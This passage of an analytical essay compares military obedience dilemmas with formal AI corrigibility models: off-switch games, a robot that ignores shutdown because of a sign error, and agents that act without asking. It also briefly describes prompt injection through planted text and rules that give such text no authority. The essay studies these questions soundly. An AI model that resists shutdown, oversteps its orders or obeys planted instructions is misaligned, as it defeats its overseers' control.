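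Stories about brave individuals also draw attention away from incidents in which procedure worked. When the radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile heading for Florida, nobody had to disobey orders, because headquarters had neither the means nor the instructions to strike back on a single report. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, notes that nuclear weapons systems are designed so that several things have to go wrong before an accidental launch or explosion, and that in most past incidents only one or two did. It adds that failures have been routine and that each one leaves fewer safeguards in place. Its figures suggest that Petrov and Arkhipov were not always the only safeguard against disaster, though they cannot show how close any single incident came to it.

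Officers in these crises often used the same freedom to act on their own judgment, whether they eased the danger or worsened it. B-59 was out of touch with Moscow, so either Arkhipov or Savitsky could settle on the spot whether to use its nuclear torpedo. Grechko and Garbuz had Anderson's plane shot down that same day because a distant headquarters had left them to judge an emergency for themselves. Perroots and Power, both American generals, had some latitude over how their forces appeared to Moscow, and Perroots chose to take no action. Removing that latitude from all of these officers would have prevented the shooting down of Anderson's plane, but it might also have prevented Arkhipov's intervention.

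The officers who calmed these crises, though, used their freedom to wait. Petrov declined to confirm an attack, Perroots advised against an alert, and Arkhipov persuaded his captain to look again. Grechko, Garbuz, Power and Harvey each took action that nobody above them had ordered. A government can let officers hold back without letting them act on their own, for example by requiring several officers to agree to a launch, so that any one of them can stop it. The United States was beginning to do something like this in 1962 by fitting some of its weapons with locks that a crew could open only with a code from higher command. A lock of that kind on B-59's torpedo would have stopped Savitsky even if Arkhipov had not intervened.

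Making it easier to stop than to start has a drawback, which Tyler's superiors discovered within the hour. Some governments have deliberately made their nuclear plans hard to stop because they feared an enemy would exploit any hesitation. Under a rule that made stopping easier than starting, the sabotage teams in Cuba in November 1962 would have attacked only after a fresh order from Washington, and the worst result for the United States would have been a factory left standing.

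## Formal models of when to obey and when to infer

Whether an agent should be freer to stop than to start depends partly on how likely the possible outcomes are and how much harm they would do, so some arithmetic helps. Most published models of obedience describe a robot helping one person, with no enemy and no delays in communication, so they need to be adapted before they can apply to a patrol captain.

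### A robot that may disobey

In what Milli and colleagues call a supervision POMDP, a human and a robot have the same goal, but only the human knows exactly what it is. At each step both of them see the situation, the human orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. The human sometimes orders the wrong action. POMDP stands for "partially observable Markov decision process", the standard name for a problem in which an agent has to act without seeing everything that matters, which in this case is what the human wants.

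The model represents her wants as a list of weights, θ, with one weight for each feature of an outcome that she cares about. If φ(s, a) lists how much of each feature action *a* produces in situation *s*, the reward is

R(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a)

which means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. Suppose the patrol captain's government gives protecting its shipping a weight of 3 and sparing civilians a weight of 5. Firing on a doubtful boat scores 1 for protection and −1 for civilians, which makes −2. Searching it scores 0.5 and 0, which makes 1.5, so an order to fire would be a mistake. The captain does not know the weights, but she can learn about them from past orders. If her government has often told her to search boats when firing would have protected more ships, it probably cares a good deal about civilians.

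The chance that the human gives a particular order is proportional to exp(value/β), where the value is what the order would really be worth to her and β measures how error-prone she is. When β is close to zero, she almost always gives the best order, and when it is very large, she orders at random. In between, she makes minor mistakes more often than serious ones.

Milli and colleagues measure two things. A robot's obedience is the probability that it does what the human has just ordered. Its autonomy advantage, Δ, is the extra reward it earns on average compared with following the order:

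Δ = E[R(s, robot's action) − R(s, order)]

A robot that always obeys has an advantage of exactly zero, so a robot can gain an advantage only by sometimes disobeying.

Theorem 1 concerns the best possible robot, which calculates the average value of θ given every order so far and takes the best action for that average. Its advantage is never negative. Because the reward is a weighted sum, an action's expected reward equals its reward under the average weights, so the robot is choosing the action with the highest expected reward. The ordered action is one of its options, so on average the robot does at least as well as it would by obeying, and it does equally well only if it would have obeyed every time.

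Under Theorem 3, this robot is blindly obedient if and only if the human is perfectly rational. If she never makes a mistake, each order, including the current one, lets the robot rule out all the weights under which another action would have been better. The ordered action is then best under every set of weights that remains, so the robot follows it. If she does make mistakes, the robot's estimate of the weights improves as it receives more orders, and it can eventually recognise a bad one. The robot can eventually gain more when the human makes more mistakes, but it also learns more slowly from her orders.

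Both theorems assume that the robot's model of the human is correct. In simulations, normally with ten possible actions and ten features, Milli and colleagues gave some robots too few features and others too many. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to but still outperformed a blindly obedient robot. Robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than if they had always obeyed.

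A missing feature leads to disobedience because it makes sensible orders look like mistakes. Suppose the government tells the captain to let a suspicious boat pass because it is carrying the other side's negotiators. If her model of what the government cares about includes only shipping and civilians, no weighting of the two explains the order. She assumes a clerk made an error and stops the boat.

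The same researchers suggest that the robot obey for a trial period, ten orders in their simulation, and record how often it would have chosen the ordered action itself, judging from that order alone. If it uses a simple method to estimate the weights, it should nearly always agree. If it often disagrees, its model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than an unchecked one when features were missing, and just as well when they were not. The researchers conclude that designers should make robots err on the side of obedience for now. The check might be less useful to a captain, since she would have to run it in quiet weeks, when her government has no negotiators to smuggle across the strait, and it might not reveal that her model leaves out such missions.

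### Orders written for an earlier situation

The human in this model sees the same situation as the robot before she gives an order, so her order may be wrong but is never outdated. Her weights are also fixed, so she never changes her mind.

Suppose instead that the government chooses the best order for Monday's situation, but the captain carries it out on Thursday, when a truce is in force. If the government is perfectly rational, she can rule out any weights under which firing would have been a mistake on Monday, but she still can't tell whether firing is best on Thursday. Obeying can be wrong even though the government made no error, so a rational principal no longer guarantees that blind obedience is best when there is a delay. Theorem 1 still holds, because the order is still one of the actions the captain can choose. But she now needs to understand both what her government cares about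 and what has changed since Monday, and old orders make the government's aims much easier to learn than the changes.

A footnote in *The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), points out that even a robot that knew exactly what a human valued could choose something disastrous if it lacked a key fact that she had. *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that together guarantee that a system that infers what a human wants will shut down when it should. One is that the system knows what the human has observed, so the guarantee does not cover a captain who has not seen the signed truce that her government has seen.

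### Orders to stop

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study whether a robot has reason to let a human switch it off. The robot is considering an action but does not know how much that action is worth to her. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait. If it waits, she either approves the action or switches the robot off, and being off is worth zero.

Suppose the robot thinks the action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 5 if the human knows which case it is, because she will approve the good action and stop the bad one. Her veto gives the robot information. If the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either well or badly.

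With a human who makes mistakes, the robot has to weigh its own doubts against hers. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, work out exactly where the balance tips when the robot's estimate follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The robot should wait if

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

If σ and β are both 1, the agent waits when its average estimate lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Doubling its uncertainty widens that range to between −2 and 2, while doubling the human's error-proneness narrows it to between −0.25 and 0.25. An agent that is sure of itself and doubtful of its principal will therefore defer very little. Moltke was in roughly that position on the evening of 1 August 1914. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis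 of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that too much uncertainty is also a problem, because a very uncertain robot defers so readily that it is too inefficient to be useful.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) argues that this willingness to stop is fragile, because the robot's model of the human may contain a programming error. In his example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. In one case in ten, a sign error makes the robot value the −50 outcome at +54. This robot takes the risky action and ignores an order to shut down, because nothing the human says could make stopping look better to it. The −50 outcome therefore happens 5 per cent of the time, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the human would be better off without the robot, however cleverly she gives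 her orders.

Carey then hard-codes the robot to shut down whenever the human tells it to, whatever it has inferred, and leaves it to use inference for everything else. If she orders the safe action first, and orders a shutdown if the robot ignores her, she now earns 0.9 on average. The fix fails if the robot can reach its goal without giving her a chance to press the shutdown button. General Ianushkevich proposed something similar in 1914, when he offered to smash his telephone so that no one could call to cancel the Russian mobilization.

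Carey's example supports literal obedience to a current, genuine order to stop, even by an agent that otherwise acts on inference. Such obedience doesn't help when the order has not yet reached the agent, and it doesn't make the agent's other work beneficial. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that responsiveness to human correction and net benefit to the human are logically independent, so an agent that always stops when told may already have done a great deal of harm.

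Even a plain order to stop may need interpreting. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a robot that can help a human for 100 rounds with two actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1. The robot proposes the bad action, and the human tells it to shut down. It concludes only that this action was bad, so it stays on and proposes the other. The post solves this by giving the human a second command, "wait", so that the robot can take "shut down" literally. A cease-fire order has the same ambiguity and may mean "hold your fire and keep your station" or "come home".

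### Two agents that would each have waited

An agent that would wait for approval when alone may act at once when it is worried about another agent. In an earlier version of their paper, Agrawal and colleagues imagine two countries whose AI systems detect the same threat to undersea cables. Each system can act immediately or wait for its government. If both wait, each country gets 6. If both act, their measures clash and each gets 3. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2.

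Each system does best to do whatever the other does. If *q* is the chance that the other will act, waiting is worth 6 − 4*q* and acting is worth 4 − *q*, so a system should wait as long as it estimates *q* to be below two thirds. Even with exact knowledge of what their governments want, both systems may act without permission because each expects the other to act. A better estimate of its own government's wishes would not help either system much, but a reason to believe that the other side is waiting would.

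The published version has a commercial example with a similar result. Two agents run advertising campaigns for one firm, and each thinks its own campaign is good and the other's is bad. Either agent alone would ask the manager before launching, but together they launch without asking because each fears that the manager would approve only the other's campaign. Agrawal and colleagues prove that this problem disappears when the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values. Military actions rarely meet this condition, since a second country's mobilization changes the value of the first country's.

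### How likely an order is to be stale

None of these models estimates whether an order is out of date, but a simple calculation can. The figures here and in the comparisons that follow are invented for illustration.

Suppose a government withdraws orders of a certain kind at a steady rate of *r* per day, and news takes *d* days to reach the agent. The captain has held her order for at least *d* days and has heard nothing against it. If the government had withdrawn it more than *d* days ago, she would know by now. If it withdrew it within the last *d* days, the news is still on its way. The chance of no withdrawal in *d* days is exp(−*rd*), so the chance that her order is stale is

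1 − exp(−*rd*)

With *r* = 0.02 per day, an order lasts 50 days on average. If news takes 40 days to reach her, the chance that the order is already outdated is 0.55, even though she has received no hint of it. If news takes an hour, the chance is below one in a thousand.

The model assumes a steady rate for simplicity. In practice, governments withdraw orders in clusters, when talks succeed or a campaign ends, so a captain who hears that negotiators have met should raise her estimate of *r*. At *r* = 0.1, a ten-day delay gives a 0.63 probability that the order is stale. A broken radio is worse than a slow ship because the news never arrives, so the delay is effectively the whole age of the order. With *r* back at 0.02, an order that is 100 days old is stale with probability 0.86, and the probability keeps rising as the order ages.

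The formula also covers only orders that somebody has withdrawn. A fast link prevents orders from becoming outdated because of slow news, but it does not help when the principal has overlooked an order, as Washington did with the Vandenberg test launch, or has not seen what the agent can see.

### When inference beats obedience

Let *p* be the probability that the order is outdated, for any reason. Acting on an outdated order causes a loss of 100, as does failing to carry out one that still applies. An agent that executes its orders literally makes only the first mistake, so its expected loss is 100*p*.

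An inferring agent looks at the boats, the weather and the newspapers before it decides. Suppose it fails to notice 20 per cent of stale orders and wrongly drops 5 per cent of live ones. There is also a 2 per cent chance that it guesses its principal wants something more drastic and starts a fight nobody ordered, at a cost of 300. Its expected cost is

20*p* + 5(1 − *p*) + 6 = 11 + 15*p*

The inferring agent does better when 100*p* is greater than 11 + 15*p*, which is true when *p* is above 11/85, or about 13 per cent.

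Suppose the agent may use inference only to do less than its order requires. It can hold fire, delay or turn back, but it may not attack anything the order does not cover. This removes the 2 per cent chance of an unordered fight and lowers the expected loss to 5 + 15*p*, so inference does better than literal obedience once *p* is above 5/85, or about 6 per cent.

| Chance that the order is stale | Cost of literal execution | Cost of full inference | Cost of inference that may only do less |
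|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 11.15 | 5.15 |
| 5% | 5 | 11.75 | 5.75 |
| 10% | 10 | 12.5 | 6.5 |
| 20% | 20 | 14 | 8 |
| 55% | 55 | 19.25 | 13.25 |

If orders lapse at a rate of 0.02 per day and slow news is the only problem, full inference beats obedience when news takes more than about seven days to arrive. If the captain may use inference only to do less than ordered, it beats obedience after about three days. A captain with a good radio should obey her orders unless she has a particular reason to think her government has overlooked something.

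These thresholds move a long way when the costs change. If *m* is the share of stale orders that the agent misses, *f* the share of live orders it wrongly drops, *S* the cost of acting on a stale order, *L* the cost of dropping a live one and *E* the expected cost of unordered escalation, inference wins when

*p* > (*fL* + *E*) / ((1 − *m*)*S* + *fL*)

Suppose dropping a live order causes a loss of 1,000, because the boat in the strait may be full of commandos. The threshold for full inference rises to a 43 per cent chance that the order is stale, and the threshold for inference that can only narrow the order rises to 38 per cent. Suppose instead that the loss from an unordered fight is 3,000 rather than 300. Full inference then needs a 76 per cent chance of staleness, and at a loss of 30,000 it is never worth the risk, while inference that can only narrow the order is still worthwhile at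 6 per cent. This is the strongest argument for letting inference only narrow an order, because the agent keeps most of the benefit of noticing a stale order and nobody has to estimate how bad its worst guess could be.

The error rates matter as much as the harm each error does, and an agent can't easily judge its own. A missing feature, like the captain's ignorance of the negotiators, enters this calculation as a high rate of dropping live orders. If she drops 30 per cent of them rather than 5, the thresholds become about 33 and 27 per cent. An overconfident agent will think it has passed the threshold well before it has.

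Limiting inference to doing less does not help when the outdated order is to hold back. A sentry whose instructions not to fire date from before an invasion would need permission to do more. It can also be hard to say what counts as less. Holding fire while staying at the line clearly does. Sailing home involves even less violence by the captain, but it may leave a convoy unprotected and tempt the other side to attack. A workable rule would have to list the permitted steps, such as delaying, warning or searching, rather than leave the agent to decide what is mild.

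### Asking first

The captain can also ask someone who knows the present facts. Suppose the answer is prompt and truthful, and asking causes a loss of *k* in time, exposure and interrupted work. She then makes no mistakes about the order, so her expected loss is *k* however likely the order is to be stale. Asking is better than literal execution when *k* is below 100*p*, and better than full inference when *k* is below 11 + 15*p*.

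If *k* is 8, asking is always better than full inference, and it is better than literal execution once the order has more than an 8 per cent chance of being stale. Inference that may only do less than the order says is better than asking until that chance reaches 20 per cent. For an AI agent that can query a status tool before each step, *k* may be close to zero, so the agent has little excuse for guessing or for following the order without checking.

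Asking works less well where slow news is the main danger. If a letter takes 40 days each way, the captain waits 80 days for a reply, and by then she has probably failed to carry out an order that was still in force or missed the fleet she was due to meet. When the reply arrives, it can confirm only that the order was in force 40 days earlier, and she could have inferred that from hearing nothing, if her government reliably sends word of withdrawals. Asking is most useful when the link is fast but the principal may have forgotten the order or may not know what the agent has seen. Rafael Quintero was in this position when he telephoned Robert Kennedy's office in 1962.

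The captain can see the boat, and headquarters knows about the truce. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies cases like this, in which each side has information that the other lacks. They prove that if one side sees everything relevant that the other sees, it can make the decision alone. A captain with a complete and current report from headquarters could decide alone, as could headquarters with a complete report from the captain. Otherwise, it may be best for the agent to ask about some things and not others.

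In one example, an assistant has a piece of code for deleting files. The code suits either old or new computers, and only the human knows which kind she has. Running the right code scores 3 on an old computer and 5 on a new one. Old code on a new computer scores -1, and new code on an old computer crashes it and scores -5. If the assistant always asks permission without saying which code it has, the owner of an old computer has to refuse every time because of the possible crash, and the average score is 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75, because the human can infer from the question that the code is new. Similarly, a captain who radios headquarters about every boat conveys less with each call than one who radios only when something has changed.

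A question helps only if the person receiving it understands why the agent asked. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that is about to pull an item from a high shelf when its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed. The retrieval is normally worth 430 to the operator, but −840 with a broken bracket. Asking reduces the payoff by 100. The robot does not know whether the operator cares more about safety or speed, and it should ask if the chance that she would want to stop is more than 100/840, or about 12 per cent. It puts that chance at 50 per cent, so asking looks worthwhile.

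The operator cannot see the bracket. She knows only that about 30 per cent of such retrievals are dangerous, which makes the average one worth

0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49

If she regards the robot's question as routine, she does this sum and approves. The robot, expecting approval, does not ask, and the shelf comes down. If both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she stops it. Tong finds that repetition can also solve the problem, either because the operator sees enough accidents or because an ignored question makes her pay attention to the next one. Neither remedy suits a decision to open fire, which may be made only once.

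An agent can also ask for approval too often. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* describes a household robot that asks before it picks up each mug and soon becomes more trouble than it is worth. *The Oversight Game* (2025) focuses on this problem, examining when to use a person's limited attention rather than what the person wants. A headquarters that receives two hundred queries a day will start to approve them without reading them, so its approval will no longer serve as a check on the agents.

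### Evidence that may be forged

These models mostly assume that messages come from the principal, but in a war the enemy can also send messages to the agent. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models a human who tells a robot about her preferences, and shows that she has no incentive to lie because she and the robot are both trying to get her what she wants.

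Suppose a soldier in the hills thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that peace has come. Leaflets announcing it would appear with probability 0.9 if it were true. If the war were still on, the enemy would forge them with probability 0.6. A leaflet is therefore 1.5 times as likely in peace as in war. The soldier's odds on peace start at 1 to 19, and one leaflet multiplies them by 1.5:

(1/19) × 1.5 ≈ 0.079

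That is a probability of about 7 per cent, so the soldier is right to remain doubtful. Ten independent leaflets multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times, or by about 58 in total, and raise the probability to about 75 per cent.

This works only if the leaflets are independent. If one office printed all ten, they are either all true or all false, and a forger can print ten as easily as an honest government can. Once the soldier has read the first, the other nine are about as likely in war as in peace, so the probability stays near 7 per cent. Ten leaflets from an army, a church, a newspaper and several families would be much better evidence, provided the soldier does not suspect that one enemy wrote them all.

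Leaflets announcing peace can also make a soldier less likely to believe in it. A soldier who thinks, as Onoda did, that very convincing leaflets are a sign of a clever enemy has in effect swapped the two probabilities. If he thinks leaflets are more likely in war (0.9) than in peace (0.6), one leaflet lowers his estimate of the chance of peace from 5 per cent to about 3, and ten independent ones lower it to about one in a thousand.

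A message that is hard to forge is much more convincing than repetition. Suppose that if the war were over, the soldier would receive a secret code word half the time, because messengers get lost, and that if it were not, the enemy would manage to discover and send the word only one time in a hundred. Receiving it multiplies the odds of peace by 50 and raises the probability from 5 per cent to about 72 per cent, nearly as much as ten independent leaflets would.

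How much evidence the soldier needs depends on what he plans to do. With the penalties used earlier, and assuming that only peace would make his order stale, a 5 per cent chance of peace is slightly too low to justify departing from the order. One doubtful leaflet raises that chance to 7 per cent, which is enough to justify looking harder at what is happening around him and holding back if it seems peaceful, provided he does not count the leaflet again as part of what he sees. He would need three independent leaflets to justify acting on a full guess about what his government wants, and eight to justify abandoning the order without looking further.

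## Why a principal may want orders carried out regardless

A government may prefer a soldier who is hard to talk out of his orders, such as one who needs to see eight independent leaflets before he will abandon them. Other governments plan around what they expect an agent to do, so the agent's stubbornness can affect a conflict before anyone tests it.

### Threats that nobody can take back

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) how rigid orders can help a principal bargain. Suppose a company's board would pay up to $20,000 for a house, but authorises its agent to pay no more than $16,000, and the directors cannot meet again for several months. A seller who knows this can take $16,000 or lose the sale. If the seller expected the agent to work out what the board wanted and pay $20,000, the seller would hold out for that price.

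Some threats work the same way. As Schelling puts it, "the threat and not its fulfillment gains the end". A country gains nothing by destroying an attacker's cities after a nuclear attack, but it has good reason to commit itself in advance to doing so, because a rival who believes the threat will probably not attack.

After an attack that the threat of retaliation was meant to prevent, an officer might reason that retaliating would now kill millions of people for nothing, and that his government would no longer want it. He may be right, but if the rival expects officers to reason this way, the threat is weak from the start. When the government wrote the order, it wanted an officer who would carry it out. Whatever is left of that government after the attack may want the opposite, and the officer has to choose which of these wishes to follow.

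Suppose the patrol captain's government owns an island in the strait that it cannot defend. It announces that if the state on the far shore takes the island, the captain will shell that state's main port, and it orders her to fire when the island's radio goes silent. Losing the island does the government 100 units of harm. Shelling the port would not recover the island and would provoke a reply that does another 20, so a captain who asks what her government wants at that point will hold fire.

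Say the enemy on the far shore invades with a probability of 10 per cent a year if it expects her to hold fire, for an expected loss of 10. If it is sure she will shell the port, the probability falls to 1 per cent and the expected loss to 1.2. The literal order reduces the expected loss by 8.8 a year. But radios also fail, and if she shells the port because of a blown fuse, she starts a war that causes a loss of 200. The order is worth giving only if the yearly chance of that mistake is below 8.8/200, or 4.4 per cent. If the war would cause a loss of 2,000, the limit is 0.44 per cent. The limit is also 0.44 per cent if the loss from war is still 200 but the enemy hardly wants the island and both invasion probabilities are a tenth as high.

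The captain can lower the risk by checking. The threat is weaker if she might decide that shelling the port is pointless, but sending a boat first to see whether the island has fallen barely weakens it, because she can still shell the port next week. If checking catches nine in ten false alarms, the original order is worth giving even if the radio has a 44 per cent chance of failing each year. Deterrence therefore gives her a reason to ignore second thoughts about retaliating, but not doubts about whether an attack has happened. Her ship must survive while she checks, which is one reason governments put nuclear missiles in submarines.

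Retaliation does not have to be certain either. Suppose the far shore gains 30 by taking the island unpunished and loses 300 if the captain shells its port. If the chance that she fires is *q*, invading is worth

30(1 − *q*) − 300*q*

This is negative once *q* exceeds 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Even a captain who will probably hold fire can deter an invasion, as long as the invader cannot be sure of it.

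Binding oneself is riskier when both sides can do it. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by letter, where each offer becomes final when signed. Each may sign before the other's letter arrives, and then "both are bound to incompatible positions". The advantage goes to someone the other side knows cannot be reached. General Ianushkevich wanted to make himself unreachable in July 1914 by smashing his telephone, but he had not told the Germans, so smashing it would have removed Russia's chance to stop without making its threats more convincing. Schelling calls binding oneself where the other side cannot see it a "needless surrender of flexibility".

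### Kahn's doomsday machine

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, described an extreme version of this idea in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, which *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014) excerpts. He suggested that, for perhaps $10 billion, the United States could bury a device able to kill everyone on Earth and connect it to a computer with sensors around the country. The computer would set off the device if five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States. Kahn wrote that, leaving aside "coding errors", this would seem the "ideal" deterrent to a direct attack.

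He then imagined using the machine against lesser offences. The United States would publish a criminal code for the Soviet Union and program the computer to blow up the world if the Soviets violated the code. The Soviets would rush to build a machine and publish a code of their own, and the first paragraph of each code would probably forbid the other side's machine.

Kahn rejected the device because it would kill too many people and kill them "too automatically", with no chance for anyone to intervene. A Hudson Institute summary of his work lists six qualities he wanted in a deterrent: it should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, controllable and not prone to accidents. A machine that nobody can stop is fully inexorable but not controllable. Kahn called coding errors an important technical consideration and then set them aside, but in the island example, whether the order is worth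 giving depends on the rate of such errors.

### The first American war plan

The United States approved its first integrated nuclear war plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan or SIOP-62, in December 1960. A full strike would have sent more than 3,200 weapons against 1,060 aiming points in the Soviet Union, China and their allies.

The evidence mostly supports the common claim that the plan would have destroyed China even in a war with the Soviet Union alone. According to the National Security Archive, the commandant of the Marine Corps objected that the plan provided for attacking "a single list of Sino-Soviet countries", whether or not each was at war with the United States. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) reports a Joint Chiefs estimate that a full attack would kill about 104 million people in China, 16 per cent of the population.

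In September 1961 the Joint Chiefs briefed President Kennedy on *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961). They told him that he could order forces to hold back from any category of target in any area, so he could have spared China. But they warned that carrying out only part of the plan meant accepting "certain grave risks". The plan's built-in exceptions covered only the Soviet satellites. Its fourteen options differed in how long the forces had to get ready, from immediate launch to fourteen hours or more.

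The reasons for this rigidity were mostly practical. The first weapons were to destroy air defences so that later bombers could get through, and removing some of the early strikes would have endangered the crews behind them. *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr, 2007) describes the "strike timing sheets" used to keep weapons from destroying each other on the way to their targets, much as the German railway staff had kept trains apart. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also argued that the response had to be simple because an all-out Soviet attack would wreck communications.

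Schelling's argument does not justify including China in the plan. The plan was secret, so its lack of an exception for China could not deter anyone. A threat also deters only if the other side can avoid the punishment by behaving well. If Chinese leaders had known about the plan, they would have had less reason to stay out of a war, since the United States would have bombed them either way.

The next version of the war plan, in force from August 1962, had five attack options, and by June 1964 the president could exclude China from an attack. But commanders had separate instructions, codenamed Furtherance, which President Lyndon Johnson approved early in 1964. These applied if nuclear weapons had exploded on American soil and nobody could reach the president or a successor. According to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction of China and Soviet Union*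 (2018), commanders could then launch an all-out attack on the whole "Sino-Soviet" bloc, even if China had done nothing. A general clarified that the bloc meant every Communist country except Yugoslavia.

American officials already knew that China and the Soviet Union had fallen out, but Johnson did not remove the blanket wording until 1968. For four years, the orders for commanders who could not consult anyone were more out of date than the plan the president would have used himself. Agents who can check their orders can cope with some careless drafting, but commanders cut off by a nuclear attack would have had only the text and their own judgement.

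### Perimeter

In 1959 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet rockets would "fire automatically", but the Soviet Union did not test such a system until 1984. That system, Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, was meant to ensure retaliation if an American strike killed the Soviet leadership.

Accounts differ on how automatic Perimeter was. RAND calls it an automated system that allows a launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leaders. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising a 2009 *Wired* article by Nicholas Thompson, writes that it would bypass the normal chain of command and give the decision to one person in a hidden bunker. Both descriptions could be right if the machinery collects the evidence and passes launch authority to the person, who then decides whether to fire. That would make Perimeter much less like Kahn's machine, since the person could still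 refuse. The Center calls the system "alleged", and there is too little public evidence to settle how it works.

Perimeter could have been useful to Soviet leaders even though they did not announce it, and so could hardly have used it to frighten the Americans. A leader who is confident that retaliation will follow even if he dies has less reason to fire on a doubtful warning. If told that five missiles were approaching, he could wait for radar to confirm them. In that case, making the last step almost irrevocable gives people earlier in the chain more time to think. But the arrangement can also fail, and RAND lists a false indication of attack from Perimeter as one of three main routes to an inadvertent nuclear war.

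### Letters of last resort

Soon after taking office, each British prime minister writes the same letter by hand to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines, telling them what to do if a nuclear attack has destroyed the government. The letters are sealed, and a commander may open his only after a long and complicated series of checks. Rear Admiral John Gower, a former submarine commander who later oversaw nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence, describes the arrangement in *United Kingdom* (2019).

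The contents of the prime minister's letters to Trident submarine captains are secret. Forces News' *The mysterious instructions to Britain's Trident-armed subs in case of nuclear apocalypse* lists the possible orders as retaliating, not retaliating, using one's own judgement, or joining the American or Australian forces. A 2016 *Guardian* list includes "Go to Australia" as a separate order and omits not retaliating. Pashby (2026), in *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held*, reports asking the Ministry of Defence about the *Guardian* list in July 2026, around the time Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer. The ministry replied that it had no documents on the options and that nobody keeps letters once newer ones replace them. James Callaghan, prime minister in the late 1970s, said after leaving office that he would have retaliated if he had felt it necessary.

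Gower argues that the letters deter an attacker whatever they say, because nobody outside can rule out an order to retaliate. The island example supports him, since a 9 per cent chance of retaliation was enough to deter there. A prime minister who privately finds retaliation pointless can therefore write "do not retaliate" and lose little deterrence, if nobody finds out. The UK government's *The UK's nuclear deterrent* similarly describes "deliberate ambiguity" about when and how Britain would use its weapons. Schelling's house buyer has to show the seller that he is committed, whereas Britain lets its rivals know it has a submarine they cannot find but keeps the order secret.

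The letters also have weaknesses, because a prime minister writes them without knowing who will attack or why, and they may be several years old when a commander opens one. A commander told to use his own judgement would have to infer what a destroyed government wanted, with nobody left to correct him. The submarines also have no locks that need a code from outside, because a crew cut off from Britain must be able to fire. Such a lock would have stopped Savitsky on B-59, but it would make the letters useless. Britain relies on slow checks instead, and its missiles are normally at several days' notice to fire.

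### Signals an enemy can fake

A government has another reason to want orders carried out regardless. If its soldiers stop fighting whenever they see signs of peace, the enemy will fake them. Onoda was far too suspicious of leaflets saying the war was over, but an army with no such suspicion would be easy to disarm.

The chance that a leaflet is forged depends on how soldiers respond to leaflets. The earlier calculation assumed that a peace announcement was more likely in peace than in war. But if soldiers start laying down their rifles after one leaflet, the enemy has more to gain from forging leaflets. Once forged announcements are as likely in war as genuine ones are in peace, soldiers can't learn from a leaflet, even a genuine one, whether the war is over.

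Governments can avoid this by deciding in advance which message ends an order and making that message hard to forge. Gower describes such precautions for British firing orders. Two officers on the submarine, neither of them the commanding officer, authenticate and decode each message using two separate sets of codes, which match those used beside the prime minister. A recall needs similar protection because an attacker would gain a lot from faking one. But codes get lost and the people who hold them die, so more genuine recalls will fail a stricter test.

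AI developers have a similar problem, because attackers may plant text in the emails and web pages an AI agent reads, such as a line telling it to forward the user's passwords. Developers therefore train models to rank instructions from developers and users above text they read while working. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, instructions inside files, web pages or tool outputs have no authority by default. A model that follows this rule will ignore a planted line saying that the user has cancelled the job. But it may also ignore a genuine cancellation that a colleague left in a shared file, a problem researchers have begun to measure.

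The model can treat the notice as evidence that something has changed without giving it any authority. It can then pause before the next step it cannot undo and ask the user. A forged notice would then cause only a short delay, though a forger who can plant a hundred a day may still stop the work.

### Rules a rival can read

A literal agent is also easier to plan around. If the captain fires on every boat that crosses the line between the buoys and on no others, a fisherman who knows this can work safely ten metres from the line. If she instead fires on crews who seem to mean harm, he has to guess how she will interpret his course and nets. But smugglers can also exploit a fixed rule by unloading just short of the line, and an enemy facing Kahn's machine could explode four bombs without triggering it.

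This advantage depends on the rival having read the order and knowing that it is still in force. On the Thursday of the truce, the fishermen knew what the two governments had agreed, but not what the captain's written order said. They could have predicted her actions better if she had followed her government's current wishes instead of the order. Governments often know more about each other's interests and public agreements than about secret orders. In 1961 a Chinese official who studied American interests might well have concluded that the United States had no reason to attack a neutral China, even though the plan called for doing so.

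### When holding back raises the danger

Restraint calms a rival only if the rival notices it. The Joint Chiefs told Kennedy that the Soviets might not be able to tell an attack on military targets from a total one. About 800 of the roughly 1,000 aiming points were military, but many of those were close to cities, and fallout would kill millions anyway. The Chiefs were defending a plan they did not want to divide, but their point would also apply to an officer who quietly left a city off his list. He might have saved many of its people without giving Moscow any reason to spare an American city.

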